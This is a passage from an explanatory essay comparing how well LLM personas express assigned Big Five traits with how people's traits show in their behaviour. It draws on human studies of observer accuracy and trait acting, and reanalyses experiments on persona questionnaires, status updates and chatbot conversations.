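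David Funder's realistic accuracy model explains this by breaking the judgement into four steps. Imagine a man who worries constantly and a stranger who sits next to him at a wedding. First, the situation has to bring out behaviour relevant to the trait, and the wedding may give him nothing to worry about. Second, the behaviour has to be available to the stranger, and he may not voice his worries until the drive home. Third, the stranger has to detect it, for example by seeing him check his phone every few minutes. Fourth, she has to interpret it correctly, and she might decide that he is bored. If any step fails, her rating will match his self-report only by luck.

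Extraversion passes the first two steps easily. Its questionnaire items mostly describe outward behaviour, such as talking and taking the lead, and almost any gathering gives people a chance to do those things in front of others. Psychologists call such a trait visible. Neuroticism and openness have more to do with feelings and thoughts, and people choose whom to tell about those. Connelly and Ones note that few people share their self-doubts or musings about art with someone they have just met.

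More time together doesn't by itself produce close agreement about a person's traits. The colleagues in these studies had typically known the person for about two and a half years and saw them often, yet their agreement with the person on neuroticism was only .14. Parents had usually known their children all their lives, but they agreed with them less than spouses agreed with each other (.36 versus .50 on extraversion). Parents rarely see their adult children among friends, where much extraverted behaviour takes place.

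Agreeableness is hard to judge for a different reason. Even friends reached only .29, and they agreed with one another less about it than about any other trait. Connelly and Ones suggest that how agreeable a person seems depends a good deal on how much the observer likes them. This fits the mock committee meetings, where students' reports of agreeable and disagreeable acts matched the film least well.

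Visibility probably also explains why neuroticism had more links with behaviour than any other trait in the recorder study, yet is the trait that strangers judge least accurately. Participants wore the recorder at home as well, and it captured them complaining to friends and blaming their partners, whereas strangers see people on their best behaviour. Pooling very different groups may also have added to the number of links for neuroticism.

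### When observers agree with one another

Strangers' ratings of a person agree more with one another than with the person's self-ratings. For extraversion, two strangers' ratings correlated .40, while a stranger's rating and the self-rating correlated .22. The corresponding figures were .30 and .12 for openness, and .23 and .08 for neuroticism. The gap is much smaller among friends, whose ratings of extraversion correlated .46 with one another and .40 with the self-rating.

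Strangers have usually watched the same few minutes of behaviour, and they may share stereotypes about what a loud voice or a tidy desk means. Both would make their ratings similar even if the ratings were wrong. Likewise, two LLM judges that read the same short dialogue may give the persona the same score only because they use the same cues in the same way.

Averaging the ratings of several strangers helps more for some traits than for others. By the formula for averages, the mean rating from ten strangers would correlate about .32 with a person's self-reported extraversion, but only about .14 with self-reported neuroticism, because strangers have so little valid information about neuroticism to pool.

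The medium affects how closely strangers agree about a person's traits. Two strangers' ratings of extraversion correlated .50 when they watched and heard someone behaving naturally. When they only read what someone had written or exchanged messages with the person, their ratings correlated .23 for extraversion and .09 for neuroticism. These text figures are imprecise because they come from just four samples with 243 people. They are still the relevant comparison, since a judge of a persona usually has only text. If judges agree much more closely about personas, it is probably because personas display their traits more plainly than people do.

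### Human benchmarks

The right human benchmark for a persona experiment depends on how the experiment measures behaviour. An LLM judge that reads one dialogue is roughly comparable to a stranger. Software that scores a body of writing is closest to the trained text models. Friends' ratings have no good counterpart in a single conversation.

All these figures except the friend's .23 in the third row use people's self-reports, so they correspond to the link between a persona's self-report and its expressed trait. The first and third rows correspond less closely because they use reports of specific behaviours rather than trait scores.

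| Human measure | What the correlation compares | r |
|---|---|---|
| Single coded acts (Gosling and colleagues) | Memory of an act and its count on film | .24 on average; .40 for the 12 best-coded acts |
| One behaviour recorded over days (Tackman and colleagues) | Extraversion score and time spent talking | .20 |
| One behaviour recorded over days (Vazire and Mehl) | Rating of the behaviour and its recorded frequency | .26 for the self; .23 for one friend |
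| One word category (Tackman and colleagues) | Trait score and share of words, notable links only | Mostly .10 to .23 |
| Trained text model (Park and colleagues) | Trait score and software's estimate | About .38 |
| One stranger's rating (Connelly and Ones) | Self-report and observer rating | .08 (neuroticism) to .22 (extraversion) |
| One friend's rating (Connelly and Ones) | Self-report and observer rating | .29 (agreeableness) to .40 (extraversion) |

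## People told to act a trait

Participants in the studies described so far behaved as they normally would. A persona prompt is an instruction, so its closest human counterpart may be a researcher telling someone to be talkative and bold for the next ten minutes.

### Teachers in front of a camera

In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Richard Lippa, introverts and extraverts taught lessons on videotape to a class that wasn't there. Each tried to come across as extraverted in one lesson and as introverted in another. Judges then watched the tapes and rated the teachers' extraversion. According to DePaulo (1992), in *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation*, the ratings ran in this order, from most to least extraverted:

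1. Extraverts acting extraverted
2. Introverts acting extraverted
3. Extraverts acting introverted
4. Introverts acting introverted

The instruction mattered more than the teachers' own disposition. The lowest-rated group was made up of introverts. Introverts given the other instruction ranked second, while extraverts given the same instruction as the lowest group ranked only third. Disposition also affected the ratings, since extraverts were rated higher than introverts under either instruction. The ranking alone doesn't show how much more the instruction mattered.

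People's own traits can still show strongly when they try to act differently. DePaulo and colleagues studied expressiveness, meaning how easily other people can read someone's feelings from their face and voice. Unexpressive people who were trying to be expressive still came across as less expressive than expressive people who were behaving naturally.

In Toris and DePaulo (1984), applicants in simulated job interviews played an extravert for one interviewer and an introvert for another. The interviewers tried to work out which type each applicant really was. They generally believed the act, and saw no difference in extraversion between real and pretended extraverts. DePaulo suggests that people busy with a conversation may be easier to deceive than people watching a tape. If so, a chatbot's user could miss lapses in character that an LLM judge would find in the transcript.

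### Overacting

People who act a trait tend to overdo it. Extraverts usually speak faster than introverts. In a study that DePaulo also describes, Feldstein and Sloan (1984) found that people feigning extraversion spoke even faster than real extraverts, and people feigning introversion spoke even more slowly than real introverts. Similarly, observers read posed expressions of emotion more easily than spontaneous ones.

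A persona's exaggerated extraversion is therefore not necessarily a quirk of language models. Overacting also raises correlations, much as the word "extremely" does in a persona prompt.

Extraversion may be unusually easy to act. DePaulo cites evidence that people fake negative emotions less convincingly than positive ones, which would make a neurotic character harder to play.

### The adjectives of a persona prompt, given to students

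In *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect*, Fleeson, Malanos and Achille (2002) instructed students to act bold, talkative, energetic, active, assertive and adventurous. Two decades later, Serapio-García and colleagues used the same six adjectives after the word "extraverted" in their prompt for language models. For introversion, the students' instruction was to act reserved, quiet, lethargic, passive, compliant and unadventurous.

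All but one of the 47 students had scored in the top or bottom fifth on an extraversion questionnaire, and the other had scored just outside those fifths. In groups of three, they held two discussions of up to ten minutes each, one about which items would be most useful after a plane crash and the other about parking on campus. Each student acted extraverted in one discussion and introverted in the other, in an order that didn't depend on what the other two had been told. After each discussion, the students rated their own behaviour and one another's.

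Participants rated their own extraversion at 5.71 on average when told to act extraverted and 2.21 when told to act introverted, with standard deviations of about 1. The standardised difference (d) is about 3.4, equivalent to a correlation (r) of .86, which is far larger than any trait-behaviour correlation in the human literature.

The students' real dispositions made no significant difference to these ratings. The test result implies a correlation of about .17 between being a real extravert and rating oneself as having acted like one, but with so few students the true correlation could plausibly be as high as .4. The study could therefore have missed an effect of real disposition as large as an ordinary trait-behaviour correlation.

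Self-ratings are also weak evidence that anyone behaved differently. Seven of the eight adjectives in the rating scale had appeared in the instructions, so a student who had just read "talkative" could tick "talkative" because they wanted to have done the task properly. A persona can likewise pick adjectives that appear in its prompt.

The ratings by the other two students are a better check, and they changed much less. Fleeson and colleagues gave no averages for observed extraversion, but we can estimate the size of the change from their significance test. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the students' changes gives about 2.0 for self-ratings and 0.7 for observers' ratings. To convert the observers' figure to an ordinary d, we multiply it by √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the ratings a student received in the two discussions. For any ρ between −.5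 and .5, d is between 0.7 and 1.25, and r is between .34 and .53.

I would not lean hard on that range.

The observers had read similar instructions minutes earlier and could guess what the others were doing, especially in the second discussion, when everyone switched. They also noticed a much clearer change in the actors' mood than in their extraversion, which is odd because strangers normally judge extraversion well.

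Even so, the correlations of .34 to .53 are higher than the typical .22 between a stranger's rating and a person's self-reported extraversion. Much of the difference probably comes from how far apart the two instructions were. The cut-offs for the top and bottom fifths, 5.62 and 4.38, imply a standard deviation of about 0.74 among students in general. If the questionnaire and the self-ratings used the same scale, the 3.5 points between the two acts are nearly five standard deviations. With that distance as w in r = d/√(d² + w²), the observed change corresponds to a correlation of .15 to .25, close to the typical figure for strangers. This estimate is too low if the students exaggerated how much they had changed.

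The contrast between the two instructions also raised agreement between observers. Two observers' ratings of the same student correlated .82 across both conditions, but only .68 among students acting introverted and .23 among those acting extraverted. Students given the same instruction behave more alike, which leaves observers less variation to agree on. Two LLM judges might likewise agree closely on a mixture of extreme personas, but hardly at all on personas assigned the same trait level.

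### A week in character

Ten minutes is a short time to act a trait. Gordon Allport thought that people could disguise particular behaviours for a while, but that a person's whole style "cannot for long be simulated or feigned". Nobody had tested this when DePaulo reviewed the field in 1992.

Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie later asked people to act like extraverts for seven days whenever they were with others, unless it would be inappropriate. A comparison group tried to be unassuming, sensitive, calm and modest. The British Psychological Society's *“Act more like an extravert” intervention has “wholly positive” benefits for many* (2018) describes the trial. Participants' phones reminded them of the task and asked six times a day about their behaviour and feelings. People in the extraverted group reported acting more extraverted, but the increase was smaller among introverts. Looking back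 on the week, introverts also reported more tiredness and negative emotion, and said they felt less authentic.

Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020), in *Experimental Manipulation of Extraverted and Introverted Behavior and Its Effects on Well-Being*, had 131 undergraduates spend one week being as "talkative, assertive, and spontaneous" as they could and another being "deliberate, quiet, and reserved". The students listed five specific plans for each week, such as giving their opinion when friends discussed something important to them, and got email reminders three times a week. Their self-reported extraverted behaviour rose and fell substantially with the instructions. The results were similar when the researchers dropped the four rating items that repeated words from the instructions, so the overlap in wording can't fully explain the change.

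Both trials measured behaviour by asking participants about it. Allport's doubt was about what other people would see, and a student may believe she has been outgoing all week when her friends have noticed little difference. Margolis and Lyubomirsky recommend using videos and peer reports in future studies.

Their students also filled in two standard personality questionnaires about what they were like in general. Scores for trait extraversion went up after the extraverted week and down after the introverted one. Margolis and Lyubomirsky warn against concluding that the students' personalities changed. The students may have been thinking mainly of the past week, or may have felt that someone told to be talkative ought to report being talkative. An instruction about behaviour can change how people describe their usual selves, so personas aren't unique in giving questionnaire answers that follow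 their instructions.

### The effort of playing one's opposite

In *The influence of cognitive load on self-presentation*, Pontari and Schlenker (2000) had introverts and extraverts present themselves as one type or the other in an interview, while some of them rehearsed an eight-digit number. Rehearsing the number made no difference to people playing their own type. It made extraverts less convincing as introverts, as one would expect if playing one's opposite takes attention.

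But it made introverts more convincing as extraverts. Pontari and Schlenker suggest that the number also took introverts' minds off themselves. In a second study, introverts reported fewer negative thoughts about themselves when they were busy than when they weren't. Self-consciousness, as well as a lack of practice, may therefore hold back an introvert playing an extravert.

### Whether acting is the fairer comparison

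The main reason to compare personas with people told to act a trait is that their behaviour has the same known cause. In both cases a researcher chooses a trait, describes it in adjectives and observes what follows. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot follows its persona prompt would learn more from Fleeson's students than from people recorded in their daily lives.

The comparison between personas and people told to act a trait works less well for self-reports. An actor has her own personality apart from the role, so a question about how talkative she is could refer to her or to the character. Researchers who give a persona a questionnaire usually want answers in character, and may have no separate self-description to compare them with.

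People also face difficulties in acting that a model may not. They get tired, feel self-conscious and forget the task between reminders, whereas a persona prompt normally stays in the model's input. They also have to control their faces and voices, and DePaulo notes that liars control their tone of voice less well than their expressions. A text-only persona has no face or voice, so people typing in character would be a closer match than people on video.

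Most of these differences make the task harder for people than for personas. We would therefore expect a persona to follow its instructions more closely than students did in a ten-minute discussion, and one that follows them less closely has done badly.

Of these differences, disposition has the effect that is hardest to predict. Lippa's introverts had behaved quietly all their lives, and some of that quietness showed when they acted extraverted. Training also gives a model a default manner, but whether that manner shows through an assigned persona in the same way would have to be tested. Lippa's design would suit such a test well. Researchers could give the same extraverted and introverted prompts to two models, one chatty by default and one terse, and have judges rate how extraverted the replies seemed without knowing which model wrote them. If the chatty model got higher ratings under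 both prompts, its default manner would be showing through, much as the extraverted teachers' disposition did.

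## Status updates written by personas at nine trait levels

The strongest evidence that an assigned trait shows in a model's writing comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, whose adjective prompt was used as an example earlier. They released a first version in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, by then covering 18 models. The researchers scored text written by four of them: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Newer models are now more capable than all four.

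For most of the project, the team worked with questionnaires, comparing the models' Big Five answers with their answers to others on matters such as aggression and creativity. But answers to two questionnaires can agree merely because a model treats all questionnaires alike, so the team also had the personas write status updates.

### From adjectives to status updates

The team started with 104 adjectives in 52 opposing pairs, such as silent and talkative, or messy and orderly. It adapted many of them from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Qualifiers then gave each trait nine levels. For one extraversion adjective they run:

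1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

Each prompt set one trait at one level and left the other four unmentioned. Five traits at nine levels make 45 personality profiles, and the team combined each with 50 short biographies to get 2,250 simulated people. Each answered the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire.

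The team then kept the 2,250 descriptions but replaced the questionnaire with a writing task. The model had to write 20 Facebook status updates as the person described, on topics including work, family and romantic life. The team ran each prompt 25 times on three of the models, for a target of 500 updates per simulated person and 1.125 million per model. The target for Flan-PaLM 540B was 100 per person.

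A program called Apply Magic Sauce then estimated the Big Five traits from the updates. Its developers had trained it on real people's status updates, and it had no access to the prompts.

### What the scores showed

The table gives rank correlations, which work like r but use only the order of the cases. They suit the nine levels because the step from "a bit" to plain "talkative" may not be the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". The first two columns of figures are averages over the five traits.

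| Model | Assigned level and questionnaire | Assigned level and updates | Weakest trait in the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .96 | .68 | Openness, .47 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .95 | .78 | Conscientiousness, .72 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .90 | .81 | Conscientiousness and neuroticism, .77 |
| GPT-4o | .97 | .82 | Neuroticism, .74 |

The questionnaire scores followed the prompt almost perfectly. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 out of 5 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, nearly the full range of the scale. The updates followed it less closely, but still far more closely than any recorded behaviour follows a trait score in people.

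Flan-PaLM's openness scores show the clearest gap between how personas describe themselves and how they write. On the questionnaire, openness ran from 1.30 to 4.78 and correlated .96 with the assigned level, but in the updates the correlation was half that. Each score drew on up to 100 updates, so a few unrepresentative posts can't explain the gap. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its low-openness adjectives, which include "unintelligent", "artistically unappreciative" and "socially conservative", don't describe one recognisable kind of writer. However, the other three models had correlations of .76 or higher with the same adjectives.

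Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated the questionnaire scores with the scores for the updates. The correlation averaged .67 across the four models. They compared this with the .38 that Park and colleagues' trained software reached with people's posts, and concluded that the models' questionnaire answers "accurately capture latent LLM personality levels" that then appear in behaviour.

The gap between .67 and .38 is partly due to the personas' assigned trait levels, which are spread evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people sit near the middle. This wider spread alone would raise the personas' correlation. Researchers can avoid this by giving personas the traits of a real sample of people, as *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) did for simulated disputes between buyers and sellers.

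### Whether the questionnaire measures anything beyond the prompt

The questionnaire and the writing task were separate requests that shared only the persona description, so that description must link the answers to the updates. The word "latent" suggests instead that a trait inside the model produces both.

The figures fit this simpler account. If the assigned level is the only link, the correlation should be roughly the product of the table's two columns, which is .65 for Flan-PaLM, .74 for Llama, .73 for Mixtral and .79 for GPT-4o, or .73 on average. The reported .67 is a little lower, so there is no extra agreement for a hidden trait to explain. The comparison is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation and because the .67 covers all 2,250 simulated people when, for any given trait, most of them had no assigned level.

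The assigned trait level correlated .77 with the updates on average, while the questionnaire score correlated .67. A developer who wants to predict a persona's writing would therefore do at least as well using the level assigned in the prompt as using the questionnaire score.

The team has made its data public, and the same data allow a sharper test. The 50 simulated people who share the adjectives "a bit talkative, a bit bold" and so on differ only in their biographies. If those who score higher on the extraversion items also write more extraverted updates, the questionnaire picks up something about the persona that the trait adjectives don't state, which would make it useful as a measurement. The difference would still come from the biographies, but nobody had labelled those with a trait level.

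The weaker claim still holds, because software trained on human posts, with no access to the prompts, could put the personas in roughly the right order. That would not have worked if the models writing the updates could only match words on a questionnaire, so they evidently turned "extremely irresponsible" into the sort of thing an irresponsible person might post.

### Shared words

Serapio-García and colleagues matched their adjectives to the 30 narrower traits that the IPIP-NEO measures. Where the list left a trait uncovered, a psychometrician on the team wrote more adjectives. Because the prompt covers the same traits as the questionnaire, a near-perfect correlation between assigned levels and questionnaire scores mainly shows that the model understood the adjectives and their qualifiers, which smaller models often didn't.

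In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of prompts that borrow whole questionnaire items. They add that it makes little sense to tell a text-only model it is "the life of the party", because it doesn't go to parties.

Some models repeated the prompt's adjectives in their status updates, although the team had chosen this task partly because it expected them to be less likely to do so there. "Depressed" and "nervous", both adjectives in the neuroticism prompt, were among the most frequent words in the updates of Flan-PaLM's extremely neurotic personas. One highly open persona called itself "pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is in the openness prompt. Such words presumably count towards the software's score, because people who post them tend to be more neurotic or more open.

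Repetition accounts for an unknown share of the .77. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, answer questions about preferences and outlook at assigned trait levels. They traced 16 per cent of the language patterns in the resulting texts to the prompts. If status updates are similar, repetition raises the correlation but doesn't account for most of it.

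The instructions also required each update to "reflect the person's character and description". The .67 therefore describes personas told to show their character, whereas the Facebook users behind the .38 could post about a delayed train whether or not it revealed anything about them.

### One post or five hundred

Averaging matters here as much as it did for Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. Each correlation in the table relates a prompt to a whole body of writing, so it gives little information about how recognisable the trait is in any one post.

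Li and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with single posts. They gave GPT-4o-mini the first five words of a real Facebook post and told it to finish the post as someone high or low on a trait. A classifier trained on some 850,000 human posts then predicted whether the assigned level was high or low. It was right 59.2 per cent of the time, ranging from 56 per cent for extraversion to 64 per cent for openness, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

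This looks like a flat contradiction of the earlier result, but pooling could reconcile the two. For a choice between two equally common levels, 59.2 per cent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about .18. Suppose that scores for any two posts by the same persona correlate .05. By the formula for averages, 500 posts together would then correlate with the assigned level at

.18 × √[500 / (1 + 499 × .05)] = .79

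The .05 is a guess, chosen to show that such a result is possible. With 100 posts the result would be .74, so Flan-PaLM's smaller batch explains little of its low scores. The experiments also differ in other ways. Five borrowed words restrict what a writer can say, GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues did not use "extremely" levels.

Their classifier is also somewhat suspect. It identified the trait level of human authors from a single unseen post with 93.8 per cent accuracy, while a correlation of .38 would give about 62 per cent. It may have learned something other than personality, such as the habits of authors whose other posts were in its training data. If so, GPT-4o-mini scored low partly because its posts lacked those habits.

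Pooling posts also helps people's scores, since Park's software used more than one post per person. But 500 wordy updates, all written to display one trait, are probably more than most users supply.

### Caricature

Personas at the extreme levels often exaggerate their traits, just as people feigning extraversion spoke faster than real extraverts. One of Flan-PaLM's extremely neurotic personas worried about drowning in the bath, then about burning or freezing in the shower, and concluded that everything ends in death. An extremely disagreeable one repeated "I hate people" until the text became a meaningless loop.

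The team picked these examples because the software gave them high scores, so they aren't typical, but they show a weakness in scoring personas with software built on human text. Hardly any human author in the training data would have posted the same sentence dozens of times, and the software can't detect that something has gone wrong. A human reader would recognise a malfunction, but the software scores the author as very disagreeable because the text contains so much hatred.

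Extreme prompts are bound to produce some of this, since a person told to be "extremely unkind, extremely selfish, extremely dishonest" would probably act like a cartoon villain too. The middle levels would be more informative about ordinary characters, but control seems to be poorer there. Molchanova and colleagues found that when they assigned a middle level, the text often came out high or low instead, usually in the direction of the model's general bias.

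Those biases were mostly towards pleasantness. Several models wrote agreeable texts when told to be disagreeable, and most came across as calm when told to be neurotic. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found no sign of neuroticism in nearly half of the texts meant to show a level of it. Some of that may be judging error, because neuroticism was also the trait on which GPT-4o agreed least with human annotators. The task could matter too, since a question about preferences gives an anxious character less to be anxious about than 20 updates on work, family and romance.

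Each persona in the status-update experiment was assigned only one trait. When Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low, the average gap between GPT-4o's low and high questionnaire scores fell from 3.5 points to 2.5. They didn't collect status updates from these five-trait personas, which are closer to what a developer would write.

### With someone to talk to

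The personas wrote status updates without receiving replies, and Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that tests over several turns of dialogue are still needed. Later work includes some such tests, but with different models and prompts.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, had pairs of personas talk for ten turns on a topic suited to one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Each persona's prompt gave it a random score from 0 to 100 on the trait. Human raters then judged which of the two showed more of it. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the raters were right 73.3 per cent of the time. If assigned and perceived traits both followed bell curves, that would correspond to a correlation of about .67. The figure comes from only 50 dialogues, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. The raters also saw both speakers side by side, which makes differences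 easier to spot than when reading one persona alone.

LLM judges were less accurate. They picked the right persona in 64 per cent of Llama's dialogues, 65 per cent of Gemma-2-9B's and 51 per cent of OLMo-2-13B's, where chance is 50 per cent. The equivalent correlations are about .42, .46 and .04. How well a persona seems to match its assigned traits can thus depend on both the model that plays it and the judge.

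Human raters gave the prompted personas in these conversations 74 out of 100 for naturalness, the highest score of any method in the study. Cho and colleagues also tried steering vectors, which strengthen a trait by directly altering the model's internal activity. Raters then identified the trait slightly more often (78.5 per cent), but naturalness fell to 20. Prompted personas in dialogue seem more likely to be bland than to overact, at least in small models with moderate trait scores.

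In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, setting a trait high clearly raised its expression for openness and neuroticism, but raised it less for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

Differences between personas also vary with the conversation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave personas a high or low level of one trait and had them talk to a partner with no assigned personality. In small talk, extraverted personas averaged 17.6 words per sentence and introverted ones 14.2. In a refund dispute, the averages were 15.5 and 14.0, so the gap was less than half as wide. The assigned traits were also harder for an LLM judge to tell apart in the refund dispute than in small talk.

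## Five hundred chatbots rated by the people who talked to them

In most of the experiments on status updates and dialogue, the persona's audience was software or another language model, but developers mostly care how a chatbot comes across to the person using it. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 500 chatbots fill in personality questionnaires, then had 500 people talk to them and rate them. This is the persona experiment closest to the human studies that compare a self-report with a stranger's rating.

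### A hundred descriptions in five jobs

Zou and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025 for COLM, a conference on language models. They took their adjectives from the lists in the status-update experiment, but used only the extreme levels. For each description, they drew five adjectives at random from one end of one trait and put "extremely" in front of each. The description of an agreeable chatbot might call it extremely kind, honest, trustful, unselfish and moral, and would not mention the other four traits. They wrote ten descriptions for each end of the five traits, 100 in total.

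Each description was then paired with five jobs: interviewing a job applicant, helping with workday problems in public service, offering emotional support, planning a trip, and teaching a complex topic. GPT-4o played all 500 chatbots. The prompt gave the personality first, then the job, then a reminder of the personality. The job could conflict with the personality. For example, the instructions for emotional support included building rapport and trust, even for a chatbot told to be extremely unkind.

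For the self-reports, GPT-4o received the description and rated statements from three Big Five questionnaires, ranging from 15 to 120 items. The human partners came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each talked to one chatbot for eight or nine turns on average, then rated it on the 15-item questionnaire, which has three items per trait.

Scores on the three questionnaires correlated strongly, with averages of .85 to .88 between any two. The chatbots' self-reports correlated much less with their partners' ratings. Averaged over the questionnaires, those correlations were .58 for agreeableness, .33 for neuroticism, .25 for conscientiousness, .23 for openness and .20 for extraversion.

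For some traits, the correlation varied widely by job. For extraversion, it was .40 in public service and .28 in travel planning, but .03 in emotional support and .05 in teaching. The correlation for conscientiousness was also about zero in those last two jobs, while for agreeableness it was between .54 and .60 in all five. Each job had 100 chatbots, so the margin of error on the lowest correlations is about ±.20.

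Zou and colleagues conclude that self-reports have weak validity as a measure of a chatbot's personality. Self-reports also hardly predicted how much users liked the interaction, with correlations of at most .19. In travel planning, users' ratings of the chatbot's conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated .76 and .71 with how much they liked the interaction. But the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the experience, so someone pleased with an itinerary may have called the planner dependable for that reason alone.

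### Worse than people, or different?

Whether .20 or .33 is weak depends on the purpose. Both are too low for a developer to replace user testing with a questionnaire given to the chatbot. But people's self-reports don't match strangers' impressions well either, and Connelly and Ones's figures for human strangers allow a trait-by-trait comparison.

| Trait | Chatbot's self-report and partner's rating | Person's self-report and stranger's rating |
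|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 | .09 |
| Neuroticism | .33 | .08 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .13 |
| Openness | .23 | .12 |
| Extraversion | .20 | .22 |

The chatbots match the strangers on extraversion and exceed them on every other trait. Their average of .32 is far above the strangers' .13 and a little below .36, the human average that Zou and colleagues cite for agreement between self-reports and ratings by others.

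The comparison favours the chatbots, though, because one fifth of them had an extreme level of the trait in question, and few people are that extreme. A wider spread of trait levels raises the correlation, so only matching the human correlation for extraversion is a poor result.

The order of the traits, from easiest to hardest to judge, is also close to the reverse of the human one. Strangers judge extraversion best and can barely judge agreeableness and neuroticism, probably in part because people are on their best behaviour with someone they have just met. A chatbot told to be extremely unkind does not moderate its behaviour in this way, and agreeableness was the trait that showed most plainly in the chatbots.

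### The chatbots that had the trait in their prompt

None of these correlations directly measures whether the persona prompts worked. Only 100 of the 500 chatbots had extraversion in their prompts, 50 at the high end and 50 at the low end. For the other 400, the extraversion score is what GPT-4o inferred from adjectives about another trait.

We can measure the effect of the prompt using only the 100 chatbots that were assigned the trait. Zou and colleagues report the average partner rating for each group of ten. In job interviews, the highly agreeable chatbots averaged 4.20 out of 5 for agreeableness (SD 0.65), and the disagreeable ones averaged 1.57 (SD 1.24). This gives a d of about 2.66, which the equal-groups formula converts to r = .80. For extraversion in job interviews, the corresponding averages were 3.70 and 3.40, and r is only .20.

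The table shows the same calculation for every trait and job. The last column pools the five jobs, which gives 50 chatbots at each end.

| Assigned trait | Job interview | Public service | Emotional support | Travel planning | Teaching | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .80 | .71 | .90 | .64 | .90 | .77 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .48 | .26 | .63 | .42 | .46 |
| Extraversion | .20 | .71 | .24 | .54 | .19 | .39 |
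| Conscientiousness | .18 | .50 | −.02 | .65 | .02 | .28 |
| Openness | .14 | .44 | .37 | .38 | .07 | .28 |

The figures for single jobs are very rough. With 20 chatbots, the true value behind the .20 for extraversion in job interviews could be anywhere from about −.27 to .59. The .80 for agreeableness could be as low as .55. (The paper also gives a p-value of .093 for conscientiousness in teaching, but averages of 4.20 and 4.17 can't produce that. The value should be about .94, so this looks like a misprint.)

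The pooled column is more reliable. It shows that assigned extraversion correlates .39 with partners' ratings, about twice the .20 for self-reported extraversion across all 500 chatbots. The prompt had a modest effect, and the low overall figure comes largely from chatbots whose prompts didn't include extraversion.

We can roughly estimate the correlations for those other 400 from the published averages and standard deviations, if we treat the paper's rank correlations as ordinary ones. Without the 100 assigned chatbots, the correlation between self-reported and perceived extraversion drops to around .1. For agreeableness it is still about .35.

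The correlations between traits suggest why. In the questionnaires, extraversion and openness correlated .65 to .73, so a chatbot told to be imaginative tended to describe itself as outgoing too. In the partners' ratings, the correlation was only .28. Agreeableness and conscientiousness, however, correlated about as strongly in the self-reports (.56 to .64) as in the partners' ratings (.56). A chatbot told to be extremely irresponsible would therefore tend to score as less kind on both measures, although nobody had assigned it a level of kindness.

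The figure of .39 corresponds to a d of about 0.86. When Fleeson's students acted extraverted in one discussion and introverted in another, the other students' ratings of them differed by a d of between 0.7 and 1.25. GPT-4o, told to be extremely outgoing or extremely withdrawn, came across about as differently as undergraduates did in a ten-minute exercise. The model ought to have done better, since it doesn't get tired or self-conscious.

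GPT-4o also did far better with status updates, where the assigned trait level and the software's score correlated .82 on average across the five traits, compared with .44 here. The status-update task asked for posts that showed the persona's character, and the software pooled hundreds of them. These chatbots were given a job to do, and only one person rated each.

### One partner for each chatbot

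A single partner may be generous, inattentive or in a bad mood, which adds noise to the rating. With many partners per chatbot, the correlation would approach r/√ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between two partners' ratings of the same chatbot.

Zou and colleagues can't calculate ρ, because no chatbot talked with more than one person. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025), two people read the same dialogues by each of 16 GPT-4o personas and rated the persona. Their ratings correlated .73 for extraversion, .69 for conscientiousness, .59 for agreeableness, .45 for neuroticism and .31 for openness. When two strangers rate the same person's extraversion, their ratings correlate only .40.

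Correcting for noise would raise the pooled figure for assigned extraversion from .39 to .46 if ρ is .73, and to .62 if ρ is .40. The lower ρ may be more accurate for Zou's chatbots, since two partners would have had different conversations, while Huang and Hadfi's readers saw the same text. Noise could therefore be hiding a fairly strong effect. It could hide less for agreeableness, because a correlation can't exceed √ρ, so the pooled figure of .77 means ρ was at least .59 among those chatbots.

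We can avoid most of this problem by comparing the group averages instead. Random errors by individual partners widen the scatter within each group, which lowers r, but they don't systematically shrink the distance between the averages.

| Assigned trait | Self-report, low and high groups | Partner's rating, low and high groups | Share of the self-reported gap that partners saw |
|---|---|---|---|
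| Agreeableness | 1.50 and 4.87 | 1.69 and 4.11 | 72% |
| Neuroticism | 1.06 and 4.87 | 1.79 and 2.76 | 26% |
| Extraversion | 1.22 and 4.86 | 3.27 and 4.00 | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 1.14 and 4.82 | 3.54 and 4.15 | 16% |
| Openness | 1.33 and 4.88 | 3.27 and 3.75 | 13% |

So noise is not the main explanation. On four of the five traits, partners saw about a quarter or less of the difference the chatbots reported. People may avoid the ends of a rating scale more than GPT-4o does, which would somewhat shrink the differences in partners' ratings. But the same pool of partners gave disagreeable chatbots an average of 1.69, so they were willing to use the low end when they saw a reason.

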